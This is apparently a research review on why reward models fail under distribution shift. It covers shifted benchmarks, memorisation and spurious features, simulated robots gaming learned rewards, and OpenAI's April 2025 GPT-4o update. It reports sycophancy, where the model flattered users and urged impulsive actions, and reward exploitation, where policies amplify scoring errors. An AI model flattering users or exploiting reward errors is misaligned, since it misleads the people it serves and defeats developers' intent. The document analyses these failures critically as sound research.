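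Anchoring failed for Qwen when the source was HelpSteer3 and the target was Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 56.8%, less than its teacher. Changing the strength of the anchoring penalty or the layer it applied to didn't help, because preserving what a network already represents can't add information about what the new annotators wanted. Even with the original labels, accuracy was only 58.4%. Anchoring also lowered the Llama student's accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3% when the source was Anthropic Helpful and the target was HelpSteer3.

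A developer might be able to spot a poor source dataset in advance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on how far apart the models scored the responses and on how well the training data covered the kind of comparisons in the test.

### When the request changes the right answer

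The best response can also change with what the user asks for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models' scores reflect this. For each question, such as what armed robbery is, language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then writes a new request to suit each answer. For example, one user needs a precise definition for legal documents, and another has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 items has four answers and twelve requests.

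The test would be useless if some answers were wrong, so Zhou and Li checked the solutions to mathematics problems and ran the code against tests. They used only harmless safety questions and removed any item with a refusal. Language models also reviewed the quality of the answers, and people inspected a fifth of the items.

Each answer is the right choice for only one of the four kinds of request. A reward model that ignored the request would therefore get exactly half the pairs right and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time.

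Zhou and Li tested 24 models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, was the most accurate on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model about thirty times larger that ranked all four answers at once, was the best at picking the top answer, at 49.27%. The Skywork model was almost level with it, at 49.16%. Some drop from the 70% accuracy on pairs is expected, because the best answer has to win three comparisons to come top. If errors were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would pick the right top answer only 34% of the time.

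The two models differed much more in consistency. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically for all three phrasings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Part of that difference may come from shuffling the answers before Qwen3-235B ranked them. Their order can't affect the Skywork model, which scores each answer separately.

RMGAP tests whether a reward model can pick up the user's preference from the request, not how it handles a change of topic. The question and facts stay the same, while the request shows, more or less openly, which kind of answer the user wants. When a reward model moves from chat to summaries, or from one company's annotators to another's, the prompt doesn't show that the standard has changed. For the travel assistant, an RMGAP prompt would be like a message from a customer who writes "I'm paying for this myself, so keep it cheap".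 A model could handle that message well and still recommend the expensive flight to a family that didn't mention money.

The benchmark also has no held-out score for comparison, since the 24 models had different training data. It shows that reward models follow stated preferences poorly, but not that they lost accuracy by moving to a new context. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so real users might disagree with some of the intended choices.

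### Training a language model in one domain and using it in another

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines what happens when language models trained on preferences are moved from summarising Reddit posts to news, from answering questions for engineers to questions about cooking, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence.

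They compared five training methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn directly from a fixed set of judgements. PPO and GRPO first fit a reward model, then use it to score responses the language model writes during training. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to human-written ones after Llama had been fine-tuned and preference-trained only on Reddit data.

| Method | Reddit posts | News | Gap |
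|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods like DPO specialise too much in their source domain, whereas GRPO avoids this. The gaps between Reddit and news scores fit that conclusion, but DPO and GRPO did equally well on news. DPO's gap is larger only because it did far better on Reddit. PPO's negative gap mostly reflects its poor results on Reddit. The human summaries also differ between the two domains, so beating them half the time may not mean the same thing in both.

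In the news column, Reddit preferences also transferred successfully with four of the five methods. Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries without preferences gave 36.1% on news. Adding Reddit preferences raised this by 22 to 24 points with DPO, PPO and GRPO and by 15 with KTO, but gave no gain with ORPO.

The biggest improvement came from pseudo-labelling, which needs articles from the new domain but no human judgements. A larger language model summarises each news article, and the developer labels the new summary as preferred to the original one. Training on these pairs raised the news score to 78.5% with DPO and to between 80% and 83% with KTO, ORPO and GRPO. Training on a tenth of the data worked about as well.

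Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model label Reddit posts, to test whether the gain came from it writing better summaries than the people did. DPO on those labels reached 62.9% on news, compared with 58.1% with the original Reddit preferences, so most of the gain came from using news articles.

These scores still overstate the benefit. Training on pseudo-labels teaches a model that the larger model's style is better than the human summary, and the test then uses a language model to judge whether the output is better than the human one. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a stock pattern that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. Each summary read well by itself, so the judge didn't penalise the repetition.

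The judge also missed a problem with the cooking answers. Models trained on engineers' preferences seemed to lose almost nothing when tested on cooking questions, but they sometimes answered cooks like engineers. When the researchers instructed the judge to consider what suits a cooking forum, the DPO model's score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

In the safety task, a Llama model trained by GRPO with a cybercrime reward model gave acceptable responses to only 39.5% of prompts about violence. This shows little transfer failure, since the rate on cybercrime prompts was only 43.9%. With pseudo-labels about violence, the rates were 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime.

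### Adapting from a few comparisons

Pseudo-labelling relies on another model's prediction of what people in the new context want. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead uses comparisons made by the new people themselves. It trains a transformer on comparisons from many kinds of people, then includes a few from a new kind of person in the model's input. The model predicts that person's next choice without retraining.

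A simplified transformer can provably fail to infer how much a person weights each feature, even with unlimited comparisons. It marks each choice +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference in features, averages the results and converts the average into weights with one fixed linear formula. Suppose there is a single feature, which always differs by 1. For someone with weight θ, the average is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A linear formula that correctly recovers the weight of 1 estimates the weight of 4 as about 2.1. It therefore predicts that this person picks the better option 89% of the time instead of 98%. With several features, the model can distort some weights more than others and so rank options wrongly.

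Sun and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of yes-or-no comparisons, but they prove it only for the linear formula. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the features vary enough, ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights from the same data.

One solution is to record how long people take to choose, since they usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in scores, and a linear formula can use this relationship.

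Response times improved a GPT-2 model's predictions in a study of 42 people choosing between food gambles, with some participants held back as a new group. Given 16 comparisons from the new group, the model predicted 63.1% of choices without response times and 70.5% with them. Given four comparisons, it predicted 58.1% without them and 60.5% with them. In simulated data, response times raised a simplified transformer's accuracy on new kinds of people from 78.3% to 89.1% but lowered it on familiar kinds from 93.6% to 87.8%.

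A travel company could ask each family to make a few choices between holiday flights and time each choice. The method would be harder to use with chatbots, because an annotator comparing two long responses spends much of the time reading.

### The shift that training creates

A reward model can leave its source context even if the users, topics and preferences all stay the same, because training changes what the language model writes. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, a 2026 theoretical paper, describes the effect for a common form of training that rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the original model. The ideal result of this training is

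$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(y) is the original probability of response y, r(y) is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Training can greatly magnify a rare error because the score is in an exponent. Suppose that 1% of responses contain a needless apology, and that the reward model scores these 3 points too high but otherwise scores all responses equally. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an apology by e⁶, or about 400, so apologies appear in 80% of responses. But only 2% of random pairs from the original model have an apology in just one response, so the error can lower held-out accuracy by at most 2 points. These numbers are invented, but *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores.

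*CriticHack* (October 2026) examined a reward model that judges from video whether a robot has completed its task. The model was good overall at telling success from failure, but it sometimes counted an attempt as successful when the robot had handled the wrong object. Training a robot on its scores could increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

Reward models don't always lose accuracy. In November, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reported a reward that stayed accurate while a small language model trained on it. The researchers checked all 25,600 responses from each training run against an answer key, and the average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers. The gap between the reward's predicted probabilities and the actual results averaged 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge. But these questions had right answers, and a reward that tracks correctness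 may not track people's preferences as well.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the growth of errors, but each round helps less than the one before. Another approach, described in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to lower the reward for responses whose scores are less trustworthy. This reduces the incentive to exploit errors, but only if the developer can tell which scores to distrust.

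### What pairwise accuracy misses

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes matter more than others. A reward model that ranks four responses correctly except for swapping two neighbours gets five of the six pairs right, whichever neighbours it swaps. But if a system shows the user only the top-scoring response, the swap matters only when it involves the best two, because the user then sees the second-best response.

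Two of Le and colleagues' reward models each ordered 70.5% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. The one trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four responses 47.1% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. Models with equal accuracy on pairs may therefore differ at picking the best response, though the difference here is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

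Pairwise accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of the scores. In the apology example, an error of 0.5 points would put the same pairs in the wrong order as an error of 3 points, but training would raise the share of apologies from 1% to only about 3%, rather than 80%.

A reward model that is more accurate on new datasets can lead to a better language model. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model over two rounds, choosing the training examples with either an ordinary reward model or DPO's implicit one, which had been less accurate on new datasets. A judge preferred the language model's responses to GPT-4's 13.9% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. This is a single comparison, and the ordinary reward model was also more accurate on held-out data, so its accuracy on new datasets may not explain the difference.

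A more direct test would be to train a language model on the reward and then ask people in the deployment context to compare its responses with the original model's. These people would need to see many responses from each model, since a reader who sees one summary at a time can't tell that they all begin the same way.

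## Why reward models learn the wrong features

Testing a reward model on a new dataset shows how much accuracy it loses, but usually not why. To find the cause, some researchers have varied one property of the training data and kept the rest the same. Others have examined which features a trained model's scores depend on. A common cause is that two features are correlated in the training data, and the reward model gives too much weight to the one people cared about less or not at all.

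### Two features that rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features that both matter are correlated. They used UltraFeedback, where each response has one score for truthfulness and another for following instructions. They replaced the original preferences with new ones calculated from

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{truthfulness} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{instruction-following}$$

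so that they knew what the reward model ought to learn. The model saw the texts and the preferences, but not the two scores. The four training sets had 15,000 pairs each and differed in how often the more truthful response was also the one that followed instructions better.

The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data and on conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column below gives the share of training pairs that would conflict if the score differences were normally distributed, which is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π for a correlation of ρ.

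| Training correlation | Conflicting pairs in training | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A reward model can learn the relative weight of two features only from conflicting pairs, where each response is better on one feature. If one response is better on both, any two positive weights will rank it higher. When the correlation between the features is 0.9, about 2,200 of the 15,000 training pairs conflict, compared with 7,500 when it is zero.

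As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs but by only 1.7 points on the held-out set, so a developer who relied on held-out accuracy would hardly notice the problem. Conflicting pairs are harder for any model. Even the model trained on uncorrelated features scored 4.8 points lower on them than on the held-out set, so about half of the 9.8-point gap in the last row is not due to the correlation. The correlation in the third row is close to normal, since the two features have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. Much more data of the same kind would help, because some conflicting pairs remain at every correlation in the table.

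### Prompts that reveal what the judge wants

More data doesn't help if the informative cases never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this using the Anthropic dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judging helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests, while those judging harmlessness saw prompts designed to get harmful answers, so the objective matched the type of prompt.

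Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels to this dataset, so that each pair had a verdict on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets in which the objective matched the prompt type in anything from 50% to 100% of examples. At 50%, the type of prompt gives no clue to the objective. The reward models always received the objective as an input, and they came in three designs:

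- The base model feeds the objective and the text into a single network, which computes the score.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared representation. It then has a separate small network, or head, to compute the score for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make this prediction fail, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

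The next table shows accuracy on mismatched examples, such as when a model judges how helpful a response to a harmful prompt is. The last column gives the adversarial model's accuracy on matched examples.

| Matched examples in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Adversarial, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
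| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When the objective and the prompt type always coincided in the training data, every model scored below 55% on mismatched examples, and the two improved designs did slightly worse than the base model. The training data contained no helpfulness judgments for responses to harmful prompts, and changing the network design can't add that information. When a tenth of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points and the base model gained 1. The adversarial design therefore helps only when the training data includes some informative examples.

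Accuracy on matched examples, shown in the last column, was highest when the confounding was worst, so a developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would choose the training set that transfers worst. The experiment was also easier than real conditions in one respect, because people who use a chatbot rarely state their objective.

### What reward models memorise

Nobody has to plan a misleading correlation for it to get into a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such correlations in two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, leaving out a different group of people each time. Every pair of responses was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. For each pair, they calculated

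$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained on the pair}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not trained on it})$$

If models are right about a pair 95% of the time after training on it and 40% of the time without it, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55. A high score means the rest of the data did not teach the models to get the pair right. The researchers then fitted another model to predict the scores from 84 features of the responses, such as length and politeness, and from the datasets' records of users and language models.

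PRISM contains responses from 21 language models. The strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each response. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they could only have distinguished them by style. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched people's. When someone preferred a response from a generally less popular language model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair.

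Recognising which language model wrote a response is a reasonable shortcut in PRISM, since some models write better answers than others. But a reward model is usually used to train a single language model by comparing that model's own responses, so the writer's identity can't show which response is better. Verhoeven and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when the same language model had written both responses, especially on pairs in the training data.

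*CHARM* (2025) reports a similar bias in widely used reward models. It addresses the bias by building new training data with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on responses from competing language models. In a preliminary test, the bias also appeared in generative reward models, which write their judgements as text.

The other dataset, Community Alignment, doesn't have this problem, because one language model wrote all the responses. There, the reward models were much less accurate on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in their English or choice of topics. However, about nine in ten people in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised a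 trait that reflects how the dataset was built.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Almost everyone who joined in the second wave had less education, so education and recruitment wave almost coincide, and the data can't separate them any better than the work bookings can separate price from time. People with less education may have had different preferences, which the reward models could learn only from examples. Either way, a developer who tested the model on a random sample of pairs, including other pairs from the same people, would overestimate its accuracy for people like them.

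Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models memorised easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one response. They would have preferred the models to learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise only the hard ones. The Bradley–Terry loss partly explains this, because a model can keep lowering the loss by widening a score gap that is already in the right direction. For PRISM, the training formula also explicitly favoured wider gaps where people's ratings were further apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also memorised easy pairs in Community Alignment, which had no such ratings.

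By contrast, the reward models relied on length more for unseen pairs than for training pairs. They seem to have learned that longer answers are better and then memorised exceptions, such as a case where a person preferred a one-word reply. The models had also learned to favour responses that comply with the request, so cases where a person preferred a refusal were exceptions too. The memorised exceptions don't help in a new context, so the reward model falls back on the general rules.

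Other evidence suggests that such rules often conflict with what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges. These models favoured structured responses, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases studied, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traced these biases to patterns in the training data of widely used reward models.

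The memorisation study has two main weaknesses. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately trained them three times as long as was best for accuracy on new data. A smaller run with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results, but a developer who stopped training earlier would probably see less memorisation. The study also found only associations between features and memorisation, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't alter a response's style and check whether its score changed.

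### Scores that barely depend on the conversation

Whether a response is good depends on what the user asked. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, tested how much a reward model uses the conversation before the response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons, then deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning. With 90% of it gone, accuracy had fallen only from 72.0% to 68.5%.

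This result is weaker evidence that the model ignores the conversation than it seems, because the researchers found that the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end, where the user's latest question is. The last tenth of a conversation may often be enough. When they deleted 97%, accuracy fell to 61.8%, so the model was using at least some of what remained. They also didn't measure how well people could judge the responses from the same fragments.

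Their case studies are more direct. They took responses that the reward model had rightly scored highly and edited the conversation so that the responses no longer suited it. The scores stayed relatively high. These are a few selected examples, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, changes which parts of the text the reward model relies on. A language model first marks the parts of the conversation that matter for judging the response. Training then encourages the reward model to give those parts more attention, which is the weight a network places on each word when it computes its output. Another term in the training objective spreads the attention out so that it doesn't concentrate on a few words. Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7% on four sets of comparisons from outside the training data.

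*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces reward models' neglect of the prompt to training pairs in which one response is better almost regardless of the question, perhaps because the other is rude or garbled. A reward model can get these pairs right without using the prompt, so training on them makes it more likely to ignore prompts in general.

DARM leaves the data as they are and adds a term to the training objective. The term increases

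$$I(\text{prompt};\ \text{score} \mid \text{response})$$

Conditional mutual information measures how much the prompt reduces uncertainty about the score once the response is known. For example, the response "Yes, you can take both together" is correct for two harmless vitamins but dangerous for two drugs that interact. If the reward model gives it the same score in both cases, the measure is zero. The measure rises when the scores differ.

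The added term would rise just as much if the dangerous answer got the higher score, because it only makes the score depend on the prompt. The preference data still have to show which answer is better. If no training pair involves drug interactions, the data give DARM no basis for scoring the safe answer higher. Liu and colleagues report that their reward models were more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and that language models trained with them were better aligned.

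Another approach is to collect preferences that depend on a stated context. Many prompts leave out something that affects the right answer, such as whether the reader is a child. A reward model then has to infer the context as well as judge the responses for it, and its total error combines the errors from both steps. Training data can cover each step separately if every comparison comes with an explicit context. In experiments on datasets of this kind, existing preference models were more accurate when given the context, but didn't make full use of it. A model fine-tuned on the new data did better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B at judging responses for a given context.

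For the travel assistant, this would mean recording who paid for each flight and including trips that travellers paid for themselves.

### Language models as their own reward models

How a reward model computes its score also affects what it learns. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward model from DPO lost more accuracy on new datasets than a separate one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates the reason. The comparison is unusually clean, because the two kinds of model can share the same data, loss function and starting network, and differ only in the final calculation:

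$$r_{\text{explicit}} = w \cdot h(x, y) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The explicit model scores a response y to a prompt x by applying a separate scoring head, which is a set of weights w, to the network's internal representation h of x and y. The implicit model has no scoring head, and its score depends on how much more probable y is under the trained language model π than under the original model π₀.

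A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit score depends on the exact words. Suppose that, for one prompt, people preferred responses that began with "Yes", and training raised the probability of that opening from 0.3 to 0.9. With β = 1, this adds ln 3, or about 1.1 points, to the score of any response that starts with "Yes". But the probabilities of all openings must add to 1, so the others now share 0.1 instead of 0.7. If they all shrink in proportion, a response that begins with "Correct" loses ln 7, or about 1.9 points, even though it means the same thing. An explicit model can avoid this if the network represents the two responses similarly.

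Real networks are less extreme than this example, since training on one word also affects related words. Still, the paper finds in both theory and experiments that implicit models rely more on superficial token-level cues. They are often less accurate, both when the wording changes and on held-out data from the source. The researchers tested other explanations for the gap and found evidence against them.

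The result concerns how well a model scores responses, and a model that scores them poorly can still write well. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, language models trained with DPO on Reddit summaries did as well on news as those trained with a separate reward model and GRPO. An explicit reward head also protects only against changes in wording. It did not solve the problem of mismatched prompts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, which used only explicit reward models.

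### Robots that learned the wrong goal

Simulated robots make these failures easier to study because researchers can write down the true reward and check whether the robot succeeds. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 computer-generated comparisons for each of three robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

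| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the robots were optimizing their rewards even when they failed. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the reward model had learned features that correlated with success in the training data but did not cause it.

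In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in almost every training example. If the spoon's position is measured in centimetres in front of the mouth, so that 10 centimetres behind it is −10, the correct reward is highest at 0. The learned reward instead kept increasing as the position fell below 0. It ranked every approach from the front correctly, but it also encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

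The robot trained to reach a target folded its arm and spun instead. In the test comparisons, the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But speed correlated slightly with success in the training data, so the reward model also gave speed a small positive weight. The robot spun much faster than any arm in the data, so even that small weight produced a large score.

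Tien and colleagues then varied possible causes one at a time:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing features such as joint speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.
- **Noisy preferences.** Errors in the comparisons made the robots' behaviour much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
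- **Missing inputs.** When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the information was essential for learning the reward and unnecessary for doing the task.

The scratching robot improved drastically only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. The model's other inputs already contained enough information to determine this, but it had learned simpler patterns instead. More data and larger networks did not solve the problem. Penalising the robot for leaving the situations covered by the training data made performance worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

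These networks were tiny by current standards and had no general knowledge. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a modern language model, which does have such knowledge, to extend a robot's reward to new objects. The robots in this work learned from demonstrations instead of pairwise choices. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag, the reward it learns may apply only to paintbrushes and so give modelling clay an arbitrary score.

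GIFT deals with this by first having a language model compare the demonstrations with other movements in the same scene and describe what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a new object, such as clay, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that aim. If it is relevant, the program treats the clay as if it were a familiar object, such as a paintbrush, and applies the old reward without retraining. Otherwise, it treats the clay as a distraction.

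Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. They counted how often the adapted reward picked the movement the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance or name, which can wrongly pair a paintbrush with a toothbrush, or used a language model to match them without first describing the aim. GIFT also worked in a smaller test on a real robot arm.

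One demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" equally well, but only the first includes clay. The language model chooses between them using common sense, which will usually be right for ordinary aims but may be wrong for people with unusual aims. Amin and colleagues note that GIFT doesn't yet measure its own confidence or hold back when that confidence is low. It also assumes that the aim stays the same, so it will keep looking for art supplies even if the person now wants to pack for a holiday.

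### Changing the data or changing the training

Developers can change how a reward model is trained without collecting new data. Most such changes target a known bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that reduces reliance on a chosen feature, and tests it on length, formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that simple linear corrections to a model's internal representations are enough for some biases, including length, but not for sycophancy or sensitivity to the style of particular language models. This may be because neither of those two corresponds to a single direction in the representation.

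Somebody has to identify a bias before these methods can remove it. Length is an obvious candidate, but few developers would think to correct for the wave in which an annotator joined the project. Removing a feature can also do harm if people care about it. For example, a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete.

*RRM* (2024) adds training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. A polite, well-formatted answer about tax can then appear as the worse response to a question about gardening, so politeness and formatting no longer predict which response wins. The method doesn't need a list of biases, but it assumes that any feature unrelated to the prompt is a distraction. That assumption is too strong if people want politeness whatever they ask about.

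Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment compares changing the data with changing the model. When the objective and prompt type were fully matched in the training data, the base model scored 54.9% on mismatched examples. Switching to the adversarial design lowered this to 53.5%, while randomising the prompts raised it to 60.0%. Doing both gave 63.7%. Full randomisation may not be necessary, since the adversarial model reached 61.3% when only a fifth of the training examples were mismatched. A developer with a limited budget would probably do best to combine a suitable design with a modest number of deliberately mismatched comparisons.

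Randomising which prompts annotators see can leave them judging answers on subjects they know little about. Asking doctors to judge answers about car repair removes the correlation between being a doctor and seeing medical prompts, but their judgements may be of little use. Randomising prompts also doesn't remove correlations within the responses. If truthful answers also tend to follow instructions, those two features will stay correlated whoever reads the answers.

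Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest addressing those correlations by generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, concentrating on cases where the reward model is least certain. They also suggest asking people to explain their choices, which could reveal whether someone preferred an answer for its length or its content. Such pairs are hard to generate because shortening an answer usually removes information too. Dou and colleagues changed the training instead of the data because they consider it impractical in many cases to build a dataset where the important information is spread evenly through the conversation.

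A developer who can't collect new data can at least test for the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the responses from certain language models, instead of a random sample of pairs. A reward model that relies on recognising a familiar writer will then lose accuracy in the test, before anyone uses it to train a language model.

No change to training can solve the travel company's problem, because travellers paid nothing themselves on any work trip. The company could let a random sample of employees keep half of whatever they save on the fare. Choosing a flight that costs 100 euros more would then cost the employee 50 euros, so the bookings would start to show how people choose when their own money is at stake. They still wouldn't show how the same people choose when travelling with children, so the company would need some family bookings as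 well.

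## Cases from deployed language models

The people who rate ChatGPT's answers are usually the people who asked the questions, so their ratings don't have the travel company's problem, where someone other than the rater paid. But in April 2025, such ratings still helped mislead OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company was sure by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

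OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

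Changes that each pass on their own can still fail when combined. In an invented example, someone describes a risky business plan, and a candid answer scores 0.6 points higher than a flattering one. Three changes each reduce that lead by 0.25. The candid answer still leads by 0.35 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.15, and training starts to favour it.

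OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. The company released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

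The A/B test was a weak check on the new signal because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained partly on those clicks should do well on them, much as a reward model should do well on held-out comparisons from its own dataset. Neither result shows whether the model's advice served people well a month later.

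The main change of context here is therefore in how the question is asked. A click records how someone feels about an answer just after reading it, whereas OpenAI wanted to know whether the answer helped. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this reading. In it, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

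Covariate shift may also have contributed. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. Reward signals that worked for coding questions may have worked less well for questions about whether to leave a partner. Training also moves a model towards answers unlike the ones people rated.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company did. Only OpenAI could know which signals it used and what its testers said, and it had little reason to invent that it overrode their doubts, which is embarrassing. The account is much weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI gives no measurements of sycophancy and doesn't describe retraining the model without the clicks, which would have shown how much they mattered. Outsiders could observe the behaviour,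 which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes as sycophantic, but couldn't inspect the training.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. That last rule could have stopped the April update only if the company had treated a vague feeling among some testers as enough reason to block it.

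### Votes in a public arena

Anyone can vote on the website Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the scores. On this scale, a language model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways these votes differ from other uses of chatbots. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out long documents, and software developers are overrepresented among its visitors. One released set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Prompts also repeat, and in a sample of about 197,000, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut an average month's prompts by a fifth.

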